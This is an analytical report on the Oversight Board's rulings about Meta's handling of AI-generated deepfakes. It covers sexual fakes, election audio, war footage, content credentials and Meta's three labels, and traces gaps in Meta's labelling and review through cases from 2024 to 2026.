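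DRF's comment relied partly on calls to its helpline, which began receiving reports of image-based abuse with generative AI after people used AI fakes against women journalists, politicians and other public figures during Pakistan's 2024 elections. It also described several cases in which relatives killed Pakistani women living in Italy or the UK in the name of "honour", either there or after forcing them to travel to Pakistan. DRF used these cases to argue against special rules for particular countries, since women can face the same danger after they move abroad. The comment shows how severe the harm can be but gives no exact numbers to establish how common it is.

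The Oversight Board cited the killings and adopted DRF's argument that an age limit can amount to dismissing the complaint. Restricting content to adults does not stop a woman's adult relatives from seeing it. Neither of DRF's two comments names Dad as an author.

DRF's proposal is much narrower than the general presumption the Board rejected in 2024, because it would apply only where there were credible signs that an image was fake. Meta already accepts a similar presumption for AI-generated nudes, which it removes without asking for proof of non-consent. The disagreement is about less explicit images, such as one of a woman in lingerie. Meta's worry about removing consensual content is more persuasive there, because people probably share many more such images of themselves willingly. Meta has not estimated how many consensual images it would remove by mistake.

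Wrongly removing a consensual post and wrongly leaving up a deepfake also cause different harms. A woman whose consensual post is removed knows about it and can appeal, although Meta may close her appeal unread, as it did with an appeal in the American case. A woman in a deepfake may have no account and may not know that the image exists. Meta could reduce the harm from wrongful removals by withholding strikes for them, as it did for removals by the bank that caught the American image.

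Deciding what counts as a credible sign is harder. In the 2026 case, the video had no AI label, and the main evidence of impersonation was a friend's report. If one unverified report were enough for removal, anyone could get a woman's own pictures taken down. Trusted contacts would help only people who had named them in advance, and this woman had closed her account. Some Board members therefore wanted Meta to consider also accepting reports from account holders who recognise someone without an account. The safest way to do this would be for such a report to trigger DRF's proposed pause and a prompt human review, with removal depending on what the reviewer found.

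## Later cases that tested Meta's labels

A label could not have undone the harm of the sexual deepfakes, but the Board continued to prefer labels for misleading political media. In three decisions between June 2025 and March 2026, it found that Meta should have put a high-risk label on a misleading post and had not done so. By then Meta had three labels, which the Oversight Board's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* describes:

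| Label | What it covers | How Meta applies it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | Content made or edited with AI | Automatically to still images whose files contain signals of AI; to video and audio mainly when users disclose it |
| High Risk | Digitally created or altered media that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter | By decision of Meta's in-house policy teams |
| High Risk AI | The same, with reliable signs that someone used AI | By decision of Meta's in-house policy teams |

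The reviewers who handle most reports cannot apply either high-risk label. None of the three labels lowers a post in users' feeds or keeps it out of recommendations. Users who try to reshare a post with a high-risk label may see a warning first, but not if the post is a Facebook reel or an Instagram story.

### The election audio from Iraqi Kurdistan

In October 2024, less than two weeks before parliamentary elections in Iraqi Kurdistan, a media outlet tied to one of the region's two main parties posted a two-minute recording on Facebook in which two men, supposedly leaders of the rival party, discuss how to rig the vote. The outlet's page had about 4 million followers, and the post drew about 200,000 views. Two users reported it, and Meta closed both reports without review. It then rejected an appeal based on a score from an automated classifier.

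Meta's election team separately found three other posts with the same recording. Together, the three posts had over 1.5 million views. The team asked a news outlet and a partner organisation whether the audio was authentic. They pointed to the stilted conversation, disjointed background sound and the results of AI detectors. Meta labelled some of the posts with the recording but not the one in the appeal, saying it wanted to avoid labelling posts that debunked the audio.

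In June 2025 the Board ordered Meta to label the post. The Board had understood Meta's reply to the Biden decision as a commitment to label every identical copy, and it called the failure to do so automatically "incoherent and unjustifiable". In 2024 the Board had prioritized video and audio over photographs, but Meta could automatically label only still images. The labels were also unavailable in Sorani Kurdish, although people can use Facebook in that language.

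Meta changed its internal guidance, according to its *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025). When staff apply a high-risk label, they now consider adding the media to a matching bank so that identical copies get the label too. Meta makes an exception for posts that clearly condemn or debunk the media. The Board had dismissed Meta's worry about such posts as unsupported by evidence, but the exception is reasonable, because a user who writes that a video is fake has already given viewers the information in the label. Meta said it offered labels in more than 70 languages and would try to add others, but it did not say whether Sorani Kurdish was among them.

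### The protest video and the end of US fact-checking

A label matters more when nobody checks a post's claims. In March 2025, days after former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte was arrested on charges of crimes against humanity, a Facebook user reshared a video that seemed to show his supporters rallying in the Netherlands. The footage came from a protest in Serbia, and someone had added chants of "Duterte", a patriotic Filipino song and the word "Netherland". The original post had about 100,000 views, according to the Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*.

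Meta's software flagged the video and queued it for independent fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. They had rated similar videos false, but Meta copies a rating only to identical or nearly identical posts, and it decided that this video's sound or captions differed too much. Meta had also not treated the arrest as a "Trending Event", which would have gathered posts about it in a separate view for fact-checkers.

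In November 2025 the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave the video up, but found that Meta should have given it a High Risk label. It also considered the video similar enough to the others to share their rating. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* asked why something so likely to deceive the public should stay online. Drawing on the Biden case, the Board reasoned that a label was enough because the video broke no rule that requires removal, but this is much less reassuring when Meta doesn't apply the label.

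The Board asked Meta to explain its three labels to the public and to build a queue of posts similar to those that fact-checkers had already rated. In February 2026 Meta replied that it already did both, according to Meta's *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025). Fact-checkers had a tool that showed them similar content. But the policy text Meta quoted about labels describes only when it may add "an informative label" and does not distinguish the three. A month later, the Board wrote that its own decisions contained the only detailed public account of the three labels.

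Meta had announced in January 2025 that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and rely on Community Notes, which users write. Fact-checkers still work with Meta elsewhere, and their ratings can move a false post lower in users' feeds, which the labels don't do. While the protest video was in the queue, Meta temporarily showed it lower in feeds, but only outside the United States. American users therefore depend more on labels and Community Notes than they did when fact-checkers rated copies of the Biden clip.

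Labels can also limit fact-checkers in other countries. Under Meta's rules, they cannot rate a post as inauthentic if it already has one of Meta's AI labels, although they can still rate a separate false claim in it. Labelling a fake could therefore prevent a rating that would have reduced its reach.

The National (2025) reported that critics thought the end of US fact-checking had reduced the Board's influence. According to Engadget, by November 2025 Meta was considering Community Notes for other countries and had asked the Board for advice on where to introduce them.

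### The Haifa video

On 15 June 2025, two days into a 12-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posted a video of wrecked buildings and smoke. Text over the footage claimed that it was live from Haifa, a city in northern Israel. The page presented itself as a news source and had 161,000 followers, but the user who posted the video was in the Philippines. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* reports that the video received more than 700,000 views. The footage included unrealistic white birds. The news agency AFP identified a very similar TikTok video as AI-generated, and several Facebook commenters recognized the video as fake.

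None of the routes to a label or a fact-checker's rating worked. Six users reported the post a total of nine times, but Meta's systems never sent it to a human reviewer. A classifier sent it to the fact-checkers' queue on the day it appeared, but no fact-checker rated it. Meta could not label the video automatically, and the poster had not disclosed the use of AI. The policy teams who could have applied a high-risk label saw the video only after the Board selected the case, which it did in November 2025, according to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025). They decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant.

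Meta defended leaving the video up by saying it was unlikely to contribute to imminent physical harm. No outside partner had warned the company about the video. The Oversight Board agreed that Meta did not have to remove it, since there was no sign that exaggerated pictures of damage would set off violence within Israel. But the Board thought Meta should have assessed the risk itself. Many of the partners Meta relied on had told the Board that the company was responding to them less, partly because its internal teams had lost capacity.

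On 10 March 2026 the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the post up without a High Risk AI label. By then Meta had already disabled three accounts, which took down the page and the video. The Board had asked Meta who was behind the page, and Meta found that the page's administrators had broken rules on false identity and inflating engagement. The page had been eligible to earn money through Stars, a Meta programme that lets viewers pay creators.

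The Board concluded that enforcing those rules earlier could have prevented the harm. For a page like this one, earlier enforcement would have worked better than any label, because people who pose as journalists to attract viewers will not disclose that their footage is fake, and removing their accounts removes all their posts at once. It does not stop other users from sharing the same footage because they believe it, and the Board found several unlabelled versions still circulating weeks later.

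Some members thought a label was not enough even for those copies. They wanted Meta to show such content lower in feeds or stop recommending it during armed conflicts, because fakes can deprive people of reliable information even when they don't cause immediate violence.

### Content credentials and a separate rule for AI

The Board made seven recommendations. The broadest was that Meta create a Community Standard for AI-generated content, separate from the one on misinformation. It would set out how Meta labels such content, when users must disclose it and how Meta preserves information about its origin. The Board reasoned that many people use AI without trying to deceive anyone, so putting all these rules under misinformation could confuse them.

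The Board also asked Meta to publish its penalties for failing to disclose altered media. In its rules, Meta said only that it "may" penalise users. Meta told the Board that it did so only after repeated failures, by limiting the reach of a user's posts or temporarily suspending some account features. Users could not tell from the rules how many failures would lead to a penalty or how long a suspension would last.

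Three more recommendations dealt with enforcement. The Board asked Meta to use stronger tools for detecting AI in images, audio and video, to give ordinary reviewers and automated systems clearer ways to send posts to the teams that apply high-risk labels, and to look for dangerous misinformation in a crisis without waiting for outside partners.

The remaining two concerned content credentials, which follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Meta sits on the coalition's steering committee. The system works in three steps:

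1. The camera or AI tool that makes a file attaches a signed record of where the file came from.
2. Editing software that supports the standard adds later changes to the record.
3. A platform reads the record, and can show it to users or use it to apply a label.

Some AI tools attach no credentials to what they produce, and users can strip credentials out before posting. *Deceptive AI on Social Media During Conflicts is a Growing Threat*, an open letter by four of the Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), notes that taking a screenshot is enough to remove them. Meta did not use credentials consistently even for its own products. The Board cited a study in which only some of the images and videos from Meta's AI tools had credentials and received the right label. Missing credentials are therefore no evidence that a video is genuine. The Board asked Meta to add credentials and invisible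 watermarks to everything its AI tools produce, and to make credentials visible to users wherever they exist.

Credentials are still useful because they can also support genuine footage. Once fakes are common, people can more easily dismiss real evidence as fabricated, which researchers call the liar's dividend. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that advised the Board on the case, reported that people were falsely dismissing authentic footage of civilian casualties. Viewers also cannot tell from an AI label whether the event shown took place. During the 2025 war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. The attack was real, but forensic analysis later found that the video was probably AI-generated. Aswad and colleagues also expected almost all social media content to involve some AI before long, in which case viewers would learn very little from a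 label that mentions only AI.

### Meta's reply

Meta answered on 8 May 2026. According to co-chair Mansour, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, it responded as follows:

| Recommendation | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Separate Community Standard for AI content | Declined |
| Review of dangerous misinformation without waiting for partners | Already part of its work |
| Visible content credentials; credentials and watermarks from Meta's AI tools; better detection | Partly implementing all three |
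| More frequent high-risk labels; published penalties | Assessing feasibility of both |

On dangerous misinformation, Meta pointed to lists of harmful false claims that it prepares with outside experts before critical events. Mansour objected that such lists cover only the crises Meta can predict. He also called Meta's refusal to write a separate standard a missed opportunity, and complained that Meta had been assessing a few earlier recommendations for more than two years.

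The lack of a decision on high-risk labels matters more than the refusal to create a new standard. Meta could add clear rules on AI to its existing policies, and a new standard would not have helped with the Haifa video because nobody with the power to label the video looked at it in time.

### The councillor and the campaigner

On 17 September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove two AI-generated videos of women in public life. It called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", according to Constantin (2026) in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*.

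One video showed a young Muslim woman who had volunteered for a health campaign. After she gave a news interview about women's health and the stigma that some conditions carry among ethnic minorities, she faced widespread online abuse about her appearance. Someone altered the interview so that she claimed to have been given an official health post. The video then showed her exercising, and giving advice about eating while she ate junk food. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the company left the video up because it did not apply its bullying policy's protection of private adults from "unwanted manipulated imagery" to fabricated conduct, and because the video did not explicitly state that her appearance was inferior.

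Meta's 2020 rule on manipulated media had a similar gap. After the Biden decision, Meta closed the gap in its labeling rules but not in its bullying rules. As with the sexual deepfakes, a label would have been a poor substitute for removal.

The other video made a Labour councillor in Scotland appear to say that she welcomed refugees even if they raped women. The album containing it drew just over 5,000 views. The councillor reported it herself and appealed, but no human reviewed the report or the appeal, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026). A majority of members found that the video accused refugees as a group of sexual crimes and that Meta should remove it as hate speech. A minority thought it was aimed at the councillor's supposed views and deserved more protection as political speech.

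The members also disagreed about how to treat such a video if it contained no hate speech. The majority favoured a High Risk AI label, while some members thought the ordinary AI Info label would be enough. Others supported removal, partly because Meta applies so few AI labels. Their argument seriously challenges the Board's approach since 2024, because a label is a less restrictive alternative to removal only if users see it.

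### Inconsistent labels and slow rulings

In a comment to the Board, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network argued that Meta should label media whenever there is a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public (EFCSN, 2026). Meta requires a "particularly high risk". It says it is cautious about copying labels and ratings because small differences in a post can change whether it misleads. The September majority also wanted Meta to use high-risk labels in more situations. A lower threshold would label more fakes, but it would also increase the risk that users stop noticing labels, which the Board had raised in the Biden case.

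Changing the threshold would not help unless someone can act on it. In 2025 the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a gambling advertisement with a deepfake of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário. The ad had more than 600,000 views and had been reported over 50 times, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *The Oversight Board says Meta has an AI deepfake problem*. Meta already had a rule against such scams, but the Board found that Meta's reviewers were not "empowered" to enforce it. High-risk labels have the same problem as long as ordinary reviewers cannot apply them.

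The Board is also slow. It ruled on the Kurdish audio eight months after the election, and on the Haifa video almost nine months after a 12-day war. It never ruled on an AI-generated video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar, posted in November 2025 when he led the opposition. The user deleted the post after the Board accepted the case, and Magyar was prime minister by the time the Board announced it had dropped the review, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026).

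The Board's 30-day procedure for urgent cases would not have solved this in Kurdistan, because the Board selected that case four months after the vote. Mansour focuses instead on Meta's delays and asks the company for clearer timelines. The Board's review can also have effects before it rules, as its questions about the Haifa page did. But those effects came months too late for people trying to find out what was happening in Haifa, so the first label has to come from Meta.
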